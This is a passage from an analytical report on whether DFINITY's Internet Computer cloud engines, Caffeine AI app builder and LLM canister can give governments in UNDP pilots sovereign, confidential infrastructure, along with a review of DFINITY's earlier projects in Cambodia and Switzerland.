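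Williams says that cloud engines, though offered as an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, will be able to run on those companies' machines, as well as on those of independent providers and a government's own hardware. Preparations for using Amazon's are under way. A motion asked the Internet Computer's voters to register six AWS data centres for "on-demand" nodes, spread across North and South America, Europe, Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and Africa. Cloud engines are still quite new. Earlier in 2026 DFINITY was running only short-lived test engines, and it said in another motion that it planned its first long-lived one to try out the product itself.

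An engine made up entirely of hyperscalers' machines would fail DFINITY's own standard of sovereignty. One with a few such machines might still be a reasonable choice, because renting from Amazon is cheap and quick, and an American host is less dangerous as one of several than as the only one. How much less dangerous depends on how many of the engine's machines American hosts run.

### Could someone abroad switch it off?

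Suppose the ministry runs an engine with four nodes, the minimum according to a participant in *ICP Cloud Engines, explained without the jargon*, a discussion on DFINITY's forum. It keeps one node in its own building and rents one each from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The engine looks diversified because each of the four operators runs only a quarter of the machines.

If Amazon has an outage, or its legal department decides that the ministry is a sanctions risk, three nodes remain, which is the minimum the engine needs to keep the service running. If the US government orders all three companies to stop serving the ministry, only one node remains and the service stops, as it would if any two of them received the order.

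The ministry would still have a full copy of the data on its own node. Nayara said it could reach less than that after Microsoft cut it off. But one node can't process new requests, and the ministry couldn't restart the engine just by buying three more machines. According to Internet Computer documentation on fault tolerance, recovering a failed subnet requires a proposal to the Network Nervous System (NNS), the voting system that governs the network.

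In theory, someone who could force all three American companies to run altered software could do worse than shut the register down. They could run it without the ministry's agreement, because the three American nodes form a group of three out of four. The fault rule implies this risk whenever one government has power over more than f nodes. Such a takeover would be much harder to arrange than a shutdown, and nobody has documented an order for one.

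The same order does less harm to an engine with seven nodes, five at domestic providers and two at American ones. The engine needs five nodes to run, so the domestic nodes keep it going and the nurses notice nothing. But every remaining node now has to take part in every decision, so losing any one of them to a power cut would stop the service until it came back. To survive an American cut-off and one domestic failure at the same time, the ministry would need ten nodes, eight of them at domestic providers.

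In general, an engine with k nodes under one foreign government's power survives losing them all only if it has at least 2k + 1 nodes elsewhere. An engine with one American node needs three elsewhere, an engine with two needs five, and the engine in the first example, with three American clouds, would need seven. Internet Computer guidance for node providers similarly says that the network is harder to coerce when its providers differ in ownership and jurisdiction.

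A node in an Amazon data centre counts as American even if the data centre is in the ministry's own capital. The marketplace lets the buyer filter nodes by jurisdiction, but a careful ministry would also want to know who owns each provider and whether several supposedly independent providers rent space in the same building.

Moving an engine to new nodes helps only if the move starts in time, because the new nodes have to copy the data from a working engine before the old ones leave. A ministry could leave Amazon this way when relations with Washington start to deteriorate, but moving would be of little use after an order had removed more than f nodes. A ministry that plans to rely on moving would have to decide in advance what would count as a warning, and perhaps keep a few domestic nodes in the engine all the time.

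Requests also pass through gateways before they reach a subnet. If someone abroad ran the only gateway the hospitals used, nurses might be unable to reach the engine even while it was working normally. The ministry's test should cover both the gateways and the power of the network's voters to change the software on its nodes.

Much of this protection doesn't require DFINITY. If machines fail only by ceasing to respond, an ordinary replicated database can survive f failures with 2f + 1 machines, so it needs three to survive the loss of one. A ministry with five such servers, three at home and two in America, could also keep its database running through an American cut-off. The Internet Computer's additional machines protect against operators who lie. That protection is valuable for a land registry that many people would pay to falsify, especially if the ministry doesn't fully trust its own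 providers, but it is less obviously worth the cost for a register of hospital beds.

Different customers also face different threats. DFINITY's Swiss Subnet, launched at Davos in 2026, runs on 13 independent providers, all in Switzerland. A foreign government would have trouble stopping it, but a Swiss court could probably reach every node. A Swiss ministry would presumably be content with that. But UNDP's pilots also include civil society organisations, and one that investigates its own government would want no more than f nodes in its own country.

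### Who can read the data?

Secretly changing a record takes more than f dishonest nodes, but a single one can read it because every node has a full copy. Adding nodes therefore makes records harder to change secretly but more likely to be exposed. For a rough calculation, suppose that each node has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The 1% is invented, and real failures are rarely independent, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact number.

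| Machines | Chance that too many fall into the wrong hands for the service to stay reliable | Chance that the wrong hands hold at least one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 0.003% | 6.8% |
| 13 | 0.00001% | 12.2% |

The seven-node engine that survived the American cut-off protects secrecy poorly. Two of its nodes belong to American companies, which puts a full copy of the records within reach of the CLOUD Act, and the five domestic nodes don't change that. Secrecy has a stricter requirement than availability. Without further protection, an engine that must stay out of reach of US courts can't have any nodes owned by American companies.

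That further protection is encryption, which comes in several layers, and the ordinary layers don't solve the problem. The nodes encrypt the messages they send one another, so nobody can read them in transit, and they have always encrypted their disks. But the records are readable in a node's memory while it runs the canister, as they are on an ordinary cloud. DFINITY also acknowledges in its documentation that anyone skilled enough to get malicious software onto the inner part of the node, where the canisters run, could have obtained the earlier disk keys.

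The ministry could instead encrypt records before they leave the hospital. The network's vetKeys system supports this by having the nodes jointly derive a key for an authorised user, so that no single node learns it. This suits private messages, but it would prevent a canister from counting the free beds in the bed register, because the canister couldn't read the entries.

### Protected hardware

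Like Microsoft, DFINITY uses confidential computing for data that the software has to read. DFINITY calls the sealed part of the processor a trusted execution environment, and it uses SEV-SNP, a version from the American chipmaker AMD.

A node consists of an outer operating system, which starts the machine, and an inner virtual machine, where the canisters run. The outer system is outside the boundary that protects data from the node provider. Internet Computer's *Trusted Execution Environments* says that without SEV-SNP, "a highly sophisticated attacker with physical access" could take over the outer system and read or alter what was in the inner one. The risk is less remote than this wording suggests, because the node provider already has physical access and a government that wants the data can hire skilled attackers.

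With SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the inner machine's memory with keys that it never releases, so a provider who looks inside finds only scrambled data. When the inner machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its software, which would be different if even one byte changed. In a process called attestation, the processor signs a report containing this fingerprint and its own serial number, and anyone can compare the fingerprint with the one DFINITY publishes for each approved release. The processor also derives the disk's key from the fingerprint and serial number, so a provider who copies the disk to another computer, or starts altered software on the original one, gets the wrong key and can't open the disk.

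Updates need a special procedure because new software has a new fingerprint and couldn't unlock the disk by itself. The old and new versions run side by side, and the old one passes on the disk key after checking that the new one is on the network's list of approved releases, which depends on votes in the NNS. There is also an emergency procedure for a node that won't start. The network can vote to let named machines boot a repaired file system while keeping the old fingerprint, and therefore the old key.

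The secrecy of the ministry's records would depend on voters as well as on the chip, because enough votes could in principle approve software that copies the records elsewhere. DFINITY says that protected nodes lock everyone out, including their operators, but a successful vote would be an exception. The vote would have to be public, with code that others can inspect, and DFINITY reports that no emergency recovery was necessary in 2025.

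The chip can also be attacked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes an attack called WireTap, which researchers disclosed in September 2025. With under $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes at the machine, they extracted a key from Intel's equivalent technology and could then forge its attestation reports. They used a forged report to join a test version of a blockchain network and obtain one of its central secrets. WireTap targeted a type of Intel chip, so the result doesn't carry over directly to AMD's, but it is a reason to care who has physical access to a server, even one that is supposed to be sealed.

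The WireTap paper recommended that networks restrict who can join as a trusted node. A cloud engine fits that advice fairly well, because its owner selects the providers. The advice also unexpectedly favours the hyperscalers, whose data centres have guards and cameras, over a small company with a rack in a rented room. AWS offers machines with SEV-SNP, according to its *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*, and so does Google Cloud, so a ministry might one day have a node at Amazon that Amazon's staff can't read. A court order to Amazon would then yield little unless the company broke into its own hardware.

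Attestation certifies which software a machine is running, but not where the machine is, as *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper proposes a way to tie a protected machine to a particular data centre. Without such a method, a government that pays for nodes inside its borders would have to take the provider's word for their location or send someone to look.

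### Which nodes have it

Very few nodes have protected hardware so far. DFINITY is rolling it out gradually as providers upgrade their machines, according to its documentation, which gives no further details. The details on DFINITY's forum are somewhat muddled.

Cloud engines did not yet have encrypted nodes that hide data from their operators, although the network had some protected nodes elsewhere. The user's guide that opened the forum discussion about cloud engines had listed the feature as "live", promising encrypted computers "where not even the operator can read your data". After another participant objected, the guide's author moved the feature to the roadmap and wrote that no such nodes were available.

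The first protected nodes ran on their own, without a subnet. In *First SEV-SNP-Enabled Node Deployed!*, rbirkner, a member of DFINITY's node team, explained that communication between a protected node and an unprotected one is only as secure as the unprotected one. The same must hold for a whole subnet, since each node has all the data. If twelve nodes are protected and a thirteenth is not, the data is still exposed to the thirteenth node's provider.

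A subnet with seven protected nodes followed on 16 February 2026. DFINITY cautioned in the announcement thread, *Upcoming Proposal*, that the subnet was "not yet a fully SEV-protected subnet" because its nodes didn't yet check one another's protection before connecting. DFINITY later had the network set a rule that bars unprotected machines from joining. The documentation still describes checks on every connection as a future feature, though nodes already make these checks during updates.

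The first such subnet had been running for almost six months when rbirkner asked for a second in *Proposal 142743*. The second also has seven nodes, in Hong Kong, Seoul, Melbourne, Warsaw and three other places. According to a later reply in *Question about SEV-enabled production subnets*, anyone can put canisters on the first subnet, DFINITY is using the second to test a trading application, and the hardware protection "is not yet available for Cloud Engines" but is coming soon. At the time of that reply, the protection covered 14 nodes in two subnets and no cloud engines.

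A ministry that uses a cloud engine can choose the countries and the operators, but every operator could, with some effort, read its records. The open protected subnet prevents operators from reading them, but the ministry can't choose who those operators are.

If a ministry started with an ordinary engine and added protection once DFINITY offered it, the earlier providers would already have held complete, readable copies of its patients' records, and no later upgrade could take those back. For DFINITY's own second subnet, the node team considered converting an existing subnet but built a new one, because a conversion would have carried over "old, non-confidential state". Until protected engines exist, a pilot that involves medical scans would be safer with invented patient data.

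## Whose AI models and chips would the pilots use?

A pilot that used both of DFINITY's tools could depend on AI models in two places. Caffeine uses models to write the software, and the finished application may use another model for tasks such as flagging suspicious scans. If the company behind Caffeine's models cut off access, the register of hospital beds would keep running on its cloud engine, but officials could no longer change it by typing requests. UNDP mentions Cloud Engines and Caffeine in its announcement, but no maker of AI models or chips.

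### The models behind Caffeine

Caffeine Labs launched the service as a spin-out from DFINITY, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Caffeine Swiss AI platform facilitates easy app creation*. If an official asks it for the register of intensive-care beds, its response depends on a setting, as Caffeine explains in its help pages. On "Instant" the AI starts building immediately, on "Thinking" it first asks up to three questions, and on "Pro" it waits until the official confirms.

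A team of agents, which are AI models with instructions and tools for particular jobs, then builds the register. In the video interview *Caffeine V3 is SUPERCHARGED (ICP)*, the guest describes how the third version divides the work. The composer agent coordinates the others. Discovery and product-manager agents work out what the register needs and pass on "contracts", which tell the later agents what to build without sending them all the code. Other agents handle the design, the backend (which stores the beds and enforces rules such as one patient per bed) and the frontend (the screen that the nurse sees). Two more agents review the result, one by looking at the screen. If the screen has a "reserve" button but the backend has no way to record a reservation, the composer can send the job back to the backend agent alone.

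The previous version ran these steps in a fixed order, and one failed step could make the whole build fail. Internet Computer acknowledged in posts under *#caffeineai* on Binance Square that Caffeine could lose track of an application's original look after fifty changes. The official now receives a draft and decides when to publish it. Caffeine then runs the application on the Internet Computer, with a backend written in Motoko, DFINITY's programming language.

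In July 2025 DFINITY's chief business officer, Pierre Samaties, said that the American company Anthropic had partnered with the foundation on Caffeine. An Anthropic employee appeared on stage with him, so there is little doubt about the partnership itself. DFINITY gave no specifics, but SiliconANGLE's *The self-writing internet* (2025), citing developers' posts, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was driving the backend work. When Caffeine opened to the public later that year, VentureBeat also reported that Claude Sonnet powered much of its backend logic. Williams told VentureBeat that "Caffeine itself actually is centralized", although he wanted to move it to the Internet Computer eventually.

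The agent team has since replaced the old sequence, but it is no longer clear which models the agents use. The help pages answer the question "What AI does Caffeine use?" by describing a team of agents that Caffeine selects automatically, without naming a model. The agents may still run on Claude, on a competitor's model or on a mixture. Version 3 should at least make switching models easier. The guest in the video says that if Google's Gemini turned out to be good at interfaces, Caffeine could use it for them, though he offers this only as an example.

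UNDP could easily fix this by asking for a one-page list of the models, the companies that run them and the countries where they run. The answer matters more for protecting what officials type than for keeping the register running. Caffeine doesn't need patients' records to build a register, but an official who pasted a real admissions list into the chat to show what the columns look like would be giving it to Caffeine and probably to whichever company runs the model. The service also gathers information about its users' roles, industries and goals from their conversations.

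Caffeine can also build a foreign dependence into the application. It searches the web while it works, and if an application needs an outside service, it can find one and look up how to use it. An official who asked for a button that summarises a patient's notes could get one that sends the notes to a company abroad. At a Caffeine hackathon in July 2025, a participant without a programming background built a water-quality application called Blue Lens, which used ElevenLabs for its voice. That was sensible for a hackathon, but a ministry would want someone to check every outgoing connection before an application went live.

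### Why large models don't run in canisters

Williams told VentureBeat he didn't expect to run AI on the Internet Computer in the near future "unless there's a special case", because companies with enormous budgets had developed the models. Yet the Internet Computer's older roadmap lists "Onchain AI Inference" as complete in July 2024, and says AI on the network would spare users from blindly trusting a central server. The two positions are compatible if the roadmap refers to small models, the only language models a canister can run at a useful speed.

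A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, it has to do roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, which is one of the numbers that make up the model. The Internet Computer limits how much work a canister may do in a single call, so that one application can't hold up the rest. *On-chain LLM inference under instruction budgets, measured live on ICP mainnet* puts the limit at 40 billion instructions and gives a formula for what a canister can do within it:

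tokens per call ≈ B / (α × 2P)

B is the instruction limit, P is the number of parameters, and α is roughly the number of instructions the software needs for each multiplication or addition. Across eleven models, α was about 1.53. A model with half a billion parameters should therefore produce about 26 tokens per call. One such model actually produced 10 with older software and 29 with better software. The formula gives the following results for larger models.

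| Parameters | Tokens per call | Calls for a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26 | 12 |
| 1 billion | 13 | 23 |
| 8 billion | 1.6 | 184 |
| 70 billion | 0.19 | 1,607 |

Each call takes at least one round of the protocol, or about a second, so an 8-billion-parameter model would need at least three minutes to write a 300-token answer (a couple of paragraphs), and a 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly half an hour. Every node in the subnet would have to repeat this work, because that is how the nodes check one another. In *Introducing the LLM Canister*, a post on the foundation's forum, DFINITY's developers estimated that even an optimised canister could only run models of around a billion parameters.

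Graphics processors, or GPUs, would be much faster because they do thousands of these multiplications at once. But the nodes need identical results to agree. A DFINITY developer wrote in the same discussion that the AI libraries he had tried on GPUs did not give them, even with the same random starting number. He suspected that the cause was the part of the software that picks the next token rather than the chips, so the problem may be solvable.

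### The LLM canister

DFINITY gets around the limit by running the model on separate machines called AI workers. An application sends its prompt to a shared LLM canister, which queues it. The workers keep checking the queue, run the model on the prompts they find and return the answers to the canister, which passes them back to the application. The workers store nothing between requests, so they are easy to add or replace.

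When the service launched, DFINITY managed all the workers, which forwarded prompts to an outside provider that DFINITY did not name. The developers planned to move this work to the workers' own machines within weeks. According to the current documentation, Internet Computer's *AI inference*, the model now runs on nodes of the network. The documentation doesn't make clear who operates these nodes or whether they are the same workers under another name.

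The maximum answer has risen from 200 tokens to 1,000, but a conversation is still limited to ten messages and 10 KiB of text, or about 1,700 English words. That is enough for a discharge letter but not for a long patient history. The only model is still Llama 3.1 8B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024. One developer in the launch discussion had already gone back to Claude 3.7 because of Llama's output.

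According to the launch post, whoever ran a worker could in theory read the prompts but not see who had sent them, and DFINITY said that it kept no log of their contents. Hiding the sender gives little privacy if the prompt itself names a patient. The developers were considering protected hardware for the workers, but the current documentation gives no privacy terms. Until DFINITY publishes some, a ministry should assume that the operators can read whatever it sends.

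It is also unclear how an application could check an answer. DFINITY says that the subnet can verify the results because the network supplies the random number that the model starts from. In principle, another machine could run the same prompt with the same number and compare the answers, provided that the software gives identical results. A participant in *Technical Working Group DeAI*, another forum discussion, objected that the LLM canister had no verification and was less trustworthy than protected hardware. This criticism seems fair for the design described at launch, because the subnet's signature could prove that a worker had sent back a certain answer, but not that Llama had generated it.

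Developers who need a better model can have their canister call one over the internet. The documentation recommends this for longer answers and for commercial models, with OpenAI and Anthropic as example providers. A ministry could therefore choose seven nodes in its own country, each with a different domestic owner, and still send every question its staff ask to a company in California. DFINITY's developers said that closed models "cannot fundamentally be decentralized", because only their owners can run them.

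DFINITY may be planning something better, called the Internet Computer Intelligence Gateway, but little information about it is available. In *Sovereign AI infrastructure*, a forum discussion that began on the day of the UNDP announcement, one participant hoped that the gateway would be "the real catalyst" but didn't know when it would be announced. Another was interested in how it would verify results when governments combined outside AI computing with sovereign infrastructure. These comments suggest a controlled connection to models that run elsewhere, but they are users' expectations rather than a specification, so the pilots can't rely on the gateway yet.

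### What 200,000 patients' scans would need

Sabin reported that Pasicko gave the example of AI that analyses medical scans from roughly 200,000 patients while the data stays under government control. The LLM canister can't do this because it accepts only text, and a 20 MB X-ray is about 2,000 times larger than the longest prompt it allows. A very small image model might fit within a canister's instruction limit, since it processes an image in one pass, whereas a language model needs one pass per token. A more capable image model would need a GPU.

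The amount of equipment needed depends on the kind of scan, which Sabin doesn't specify. A chest X-ray is a single picture, while a CT scan is a stack of pictures through the body, and 300 of them at half a megabyte each make 150 MB. The table below assumes one scan per patient, a specialised model that takes a tenth of a second for an X-ray and 30 seconds for a CT scan, and a 100-megabit line from the hospitals. These speeds are guesses, and a real project would measure them on its own machines.

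| | Chest X-rays | Chest CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of all the images | 4 TB | 30 TB |
| Copies on all nodes of a four-node engine | 16 TB | 120 TB |
| Time to send the images over the line | 3.7 days | 28 days |
| Time to analyse them on one GPU | 5.6 hours | 69 days |

Even if the model ran ten times slower than assumed, one GPU could process the whole X-ray archive in a little over two days. With the same slowdown, the CT scans would take one GPU nearly two years, but eight GPUs could finish them in about three months. Neither job needs the kind of data centre people usually associate with "national AI infrastructure".

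Storage is more difficult. Each node holds a full copy of its engine's data, so the CT scans would fill eight engines of the largest machines, or 32 nodes, with little benefit. It would make more sense to leave the images in the hospitals' archive and give the engine only the results, such as "possible nodule, upper left lung". At a kilobyte per patient, the results come to 200 MB, which fits in one canister. They are still sensitive, and an operator who can read a node's memory could read them.

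The images will stay in the country only if a domestic operator controls every machine that stores or decrypts them, including the backups. The hospitals need the model's file on their own machine, because using a model that only its maker can run means sending the images to the maker. That machine also needs its own GPUs, since renting them in an American company's local data centre could leave the images subject to the CLOUD Act. A foreign supplier's engineer who logs in to repair the server may also be able to see everything on it.

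The ministry therefore needs people who can run the server without that engineer, but it needs radiologists even more. They would first have to read perhaps a thousand local scans themselves and compare their findings with the model's, because a model trained on other patients and scanners may do worse on these. The GPU would then process all the X-rays within a day, but if the model flags 5% of them, a doctor has to check 10,000 images. At three minutes each, this takes 500 hours, or about three months of one radiologist's time.

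In this arrangement, the AI part of the pilot would run on a fairly ordinary server in a hospital basement. DFINITY's network would protect the list of findings from tampering, which could be worthwhile. But the images would stay under government control because the ministry owned the server and could download the model, and a government could do that without DFINITY. If the pilot succeeds, UNDP should distinguish what the network contributed from what the server and model contributed.

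### Models that a government can keep

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone can download. Once the ministry has the file, the maker can't switch the model off or raise its price, and if the model runs on a machine without an internet connection, it can't send anything back to the maker. The maker can stop publishing new versions, but the ministry's copy will keep working.

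In 2023, the best closed models led downloadable ones by a very large margin on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the gap stayed small for nearly a year, until new closed models pulled ahead again. The research group Epoch AI found that downloadable models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index of model capability.

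That average may make the open models look slightly better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Even a ten-month lag is short for a ministry, since procurement could easily take that long.

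The best downloadable models are also very large, and a small model that fits on a hospital's server will be further behind. To run quickly, a model has to fit in the GPUs' memory. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, takes up 807 GB, or about two bytes per parameter. It uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster, but all 397 billion have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. The estimates below assume two bytes per parameter for the other models and 100 GB of memory per GPU, and they don't include working space.

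| Model | Maker | Parameters | Memory | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta (US) | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | 27 billion | 54 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba (China) | 397 billion | 807 GB | 9 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI (China) | 744 billion | 1.5 TB | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 56 |

Compressed versions of Qwen3.5, which store less precise numbers, take up between 94 and 462 GB, so they would need only one to five GPUs, with some loss of quality. Kimi K3, which Tunguz lists at 2.8 trillion parameters, would still need 14 GPUs when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Williams told Tech.eu that most organisations don't need much computing power and could run a cloud engine for "a few hundred dollars a month". That may be true of hosting, but a ministry that wants to run Kimi K3 on its own premises would need a much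 larger budget.

Most of the pilots probably won't need a model of that size. Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop and on a small Nvidia desktop. That model has more than three times as many parameters as the one in the LLM canister, and a model like it could summarise discharge letters or sort citizens' complaints inside the ministry's own building. For the scans, a specialised image model matters more than any of these general ones.

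A government that adopts the strongest open-weight models will usually be adopting Chinese ones. A ministry that avoids Alibaba Cloud because of China's intelligence law could still run Alibaba's Qwen. This would be much safer than renting Alibaba's servers, since the law can't compel a company to hand over data it never receives. But a model's maker shapes its answers. A participant in the discussion of the LLM canister pointed out that some models give neutral answers about Taiwan while others take a strong position. This hardly matters for reading an X-ray, but it does matter when a foreign ministry drafts a briefing. Testing the model before using it and keeping a second model from another country on the same machine both reduce the risk.

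### The chips underneath

Even a ministry that owns its servers and downloads its models will usually buy foreign chips. The protected nodes on the Internet Computer use processors from the American company AMD. In The Enterprise AI Show's *A Cloud Nobody Owns*, Williams says he created the network because he thought a conventional software stack, down to the chips, could never be fully secure. When the host pressed him on how the network protects data, he pointed to AMD's hardware protection and to the owner's choice of trusted providers.

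The usual supplier of GPUs is Nvidia, which is also American. Chinese chips are now an alternative. Zhipu AI says it trained GLM-5 and runs it entirely on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, S&P Global (2026) reported. That shows that large models don't require American hardware, but a country that switched to Huawei would still depend on a foreign supplier.

The dependence on chips causes trouble more slowly than the others, because a GPU already delivered keeps working if its maker stops selling to the country. The machines that hold the GPUs can come from several suppliers, including DFINITY. The foundation was to supply hardware for Pakistan's national subnet under its agreement with the country, according to Axios' *Pakistan moves towards sovereign AI* (2026). The table shows who would supply each layer of a pilot and how soon the ministry would notice if that supplier withdrew.

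| Layer | Likely supplier | If the supplier withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AMD for protected nodes; Nvidia or possibly Huawei for GPUs | Existing machines keep working, but replacements become hard to buy |
| Machines | Independent node providers, hyperscalers, DFINITY or the government | The service continues if enough nodes remain |
| Hosting software | DFINITY, with updates subject to the network's votes | The current version keeps running, but someone else has to fix its faults |
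| Model that writes the software | Not public; Claude did much of the work in 2025 | Finished applications keep running, but Caffeine needs another model to change them |
| Model inside the application, run by someone else | OpenAI, Anthropic or a similar company, or the operators behind the LLM canister | The AI function stops at once |
| Model inside the application, run by the ministry | Mostly Chinese companies, some American ones | The downloaded copy keeps working, without new versions |
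| Application | Caffeine or the government's own developers | It keeps running, but the ministry has to find someone to maintain it |

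## What have DFINITY's earlier government projects delivered?

Before UNDP announced the new pilots, DFINITY had signed agreements for work in Cambodia and Pakistan, and a private company had launched a Swiss version of DFINITY's cloud. So far these projects have produced one running subnet and, according to a Pakistani official, several live applications. Nobody seems to have named a public service that runs on them or published user numbers. The table gives the latest public information on each project.

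| Project | Agreement | What exists | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, credentials for small firms | UNDP and DFINITY, July 2024 | A working group; a platform that was not yet in operation in December 2025 | None reported |
| Cambodia, science ministry | Letter of intent | Nothing public | None reported |
| Swiss Subnet | A private company rents the subnet | A subnet with 13 node providers, launched in January 2026 | None named |
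| Pakistan | Memorandum, February 2026 | A national subnet under construction in July 2026; "several" applications in August | No names or numbers |

### Cambodia: how a credential was to work

A seamstress who wants to borrow $2,000 for new machines often has to offer the bank land or a building as collateral. If she owns neither, she may get no loan, even if she has paid every electricity bill on time and has a year's orders from a clothing company. The bank has no cheap way to check those things. Universal Trusted Credentials (UTC), which UNDP (2023) launched with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the Bank of Ghana and two other partners, is supposed to provide one.

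Mitha, Schultz-Lorentzen and colleagues (2023), in *White Paper on Universal Trusted Credentials (UTC)*, list 40 indicators that would make up a firm's credential. Ten identify the business, 15 cover its trade, bills and qualifications, 13 cover its finances, and two concern the environment. Each indicator has a "trusted data source", which supplies the information or confirms it. For the seamstress, the process would go roughly like this:

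1. The tax authority confirms her tax number and the company register confirms her firm's name, so the lender knows that the business exists.
2. The electricity company confirms that she has paid on time for six months, which suggests that she intends to pay her debts.
3. A bank confirms her contract with the clothing company, which suggests that she will be able to pay them.
4. An issuer turns the confirmed data into a digital credential, which lenders can normally see only with her consent.
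5. A lender reads the credential and decides whether to lend to her with less collateral or none.

A blockchain is useful mainly in the fourth step, because it makes the credential hard to alter afterwards. It is optional, as Mitha and colleagues write that an issuer could use a blockchain "or other formats". A blockchain also cannot correct the error if an electricity company has recorded the wrong customer's payments.

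A more basic weakness is that 13 of the 40 indicators come, or could come, from a bank or credit bureau. These include whether the firm has borrowed in the past year and whether it has a satisfactory credit history. A seamstress who has never had a loan will lack some of this data, although the scheme is largely meant for people like her. Mitha and colleagues partly deal with this by letting each country give more weight to alternative data, such as utility bills, but lenders would still have to accept that weighting.

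### Cambodia: what the pilot produced

On 3 July 2024 UNDP announced that DFINITY would develop and test a prototype of the data platform for a pilot in Cambodia. After the pilot, the project was to expand to ten countries. The white paper had proposed starting in Cambodia, Ghana, Indonesia and Rwanda.

Ghana has the best results. *Operationalising the Universal Trusted Credentials* (Puricelli, 2024), by a sustainable finance specialist at UNDP, summarises the first year. The Bank of Ghana reported half a million dollars in loans, and more than 4,000 small firms had completed financial literacy training. Cambodia had set up a working group under its central bank to guide the project.

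Ghana's results provide little information about DFINITY. Puricelli was reporting on a meeting held on the day UNDP announced the partnership, before DFINITY had developed its prototype for Cambodia. The results are some evidence that lenders will use this kind of data, though it would help to know how many of the loans the banks would have made anyway and how many borrowers repaid them.

In a summary of its results in Cambodia up to April 2025, UNDP described UTC as a blockchain technology "being deployed" as an alternative to lending against collateral, but gave no figures for firms, banks or loans. It did give figures for other work, including 9,400 farmers with solar-powered irrigation, 146 officials trained to use flood models, and $9.6 million in private finance that women-owned small firms obtained through a guarantee scheme. In such a scheme, a guarantor promises to cover some of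 the lender's losses, which is an older and simpler way to help firms that lack collateral. The other two projects listed with UTC under "Innovation" had no figures either, so UNDP may just have considered all three too new to measure.

The platform was not in operation by the end of 2025. On 9 December 2025, 17 months after the DFINITY announcement, Cambodia's central bank and UNDP signed a memorandum that included plans for "operationalizing" it. UNDP's *National Bank of Cambodia and United Nations Development Programme Sign MoU* (2025) describes UTC as a verified digital profile of a business and mentions neither DFINITY nor a blockchain. The central bank may still intend to use DFINITY's prototype, or it may have chosen something else.

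UNDP Cambodia's *Q1 Newsletter 2026* (2026) doesn't mention UTC, though it covers other work with the central bank, on wider use of the national currency, and a study visit to Singapore on digital identity. This is only weak evidence that the project had stalled, since a newsletter doesn't cover everything.

Cambodia is also working on another way to check business data. According to BIIA's *TSC, CBC sign MoU to advance e-KYB adoption*, the Techo Startup Center and its partner, Cambodia's credit bureau, agreed to promote electronic checks on companies. A deputy governor of the central bank chairs the credit bureau's board, so the central bank presumably knows both projects well. If lenders can soon verify a company's registration through the credit bureau, UTC will have to offer more, perhaps the payment records and supply contracts.

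There is no public sign that a Cambodian firm has obtained a loan with a credential, or that a second country uses DFINITY's platform. The software may not be the main reason, since even a good prototype would depend on the banks and other data providers. The 40 indicators come from tax offices, utilities, telephone companies and banks, and each has to agree to share data and keep it up to date. At the meeting that Puricelli described, participants called the banks' trust crucial, and one point raised among technology partners was that access to finance was also an economic problem.

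DFINITY also signed a letter of intent with Cambodia's Ministry of Industry, Science, Technology and Innovation during Singapore Blockchain Week. In a press release on Silicon Canals, DFINITY said the partners planned to work on research, training and support for entrepreneurs, and to explore uses of its technology in smart cities. Neither side seems to have announced a project since.

In the same release, Williams says systems on the Internet Computer are "immune to cyber attack, and cannot crash". Governments should not rely on this claim, because a subnet stops if too many of its nodes fail, and an attacker can still get in with a stolen password.

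### Switzerland: a national subnet without a government

The Swiss Subnet is a private project. The crypto exchange MEXC's site carried the news as *Internet Computer Launches First National Subnet in Switzerland at Davos 2026*, but "national" refers to where the machines are. Swiss Subnet AG set out the plan on DFINITY's forum in *Introducing the Swiss Subnet*. A participant there noted that the proposal reserved funds to rent a subnet that did not exist yet. The company became the first to rent a subnet in 2025, according to *New DEMO*, a summary of the company's product demo video.

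DFINITY announced the subnet's launch at an event in Davos in January 2026, during World Economic Forum week. The subnet's 13 nodes belong to different providers. In *Swiss Subnet*, another forum discussion, a data-centre company from near Lausanne says it is one of these providers and has been in business for 15 years. This suggests that DFINITY and Swiss Subnet AG could attract ordinary hosting companies from outside the blockchain industry. Any government that wanted a similar subnet would have to do the same.

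Tech.eu places all 13 providers in Switzerland, while MEXC and the video summary also mention Liechtenstein. The difference matters because the company promises on its website, *Sovereign Secure*, that all its machines operate under Swiss legal authority, and Liechtenstein has its own courts. A single node there could put a full copy of the data under their jurisdiction, although Swiss courts could still stop the subnet unless at least nine of its nodes were in Liechtenstein.

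The summary also says that the company offers machines for "full encryption". But DFINITY has reported hardware protection on only two subnets, and the Swiss Subnet is not one of them. The machines may support this protection but not have it switched on, so a customer with confidential data should ask whether it is active.

No public body or company has said publicly that it is a customer. In the video, a speaker says the company is working with DFINITY to take cloud engines from a "small pilot" to "production ready for corporates and governments". Swiss Subnet calls the service "live" on its website but lists the papers on its architecture and governance as "coming soon". The machines may well be running, but a ministry would probably want to read those papers before moving anything important onto them.

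### Pakistan: what the memorandum covers

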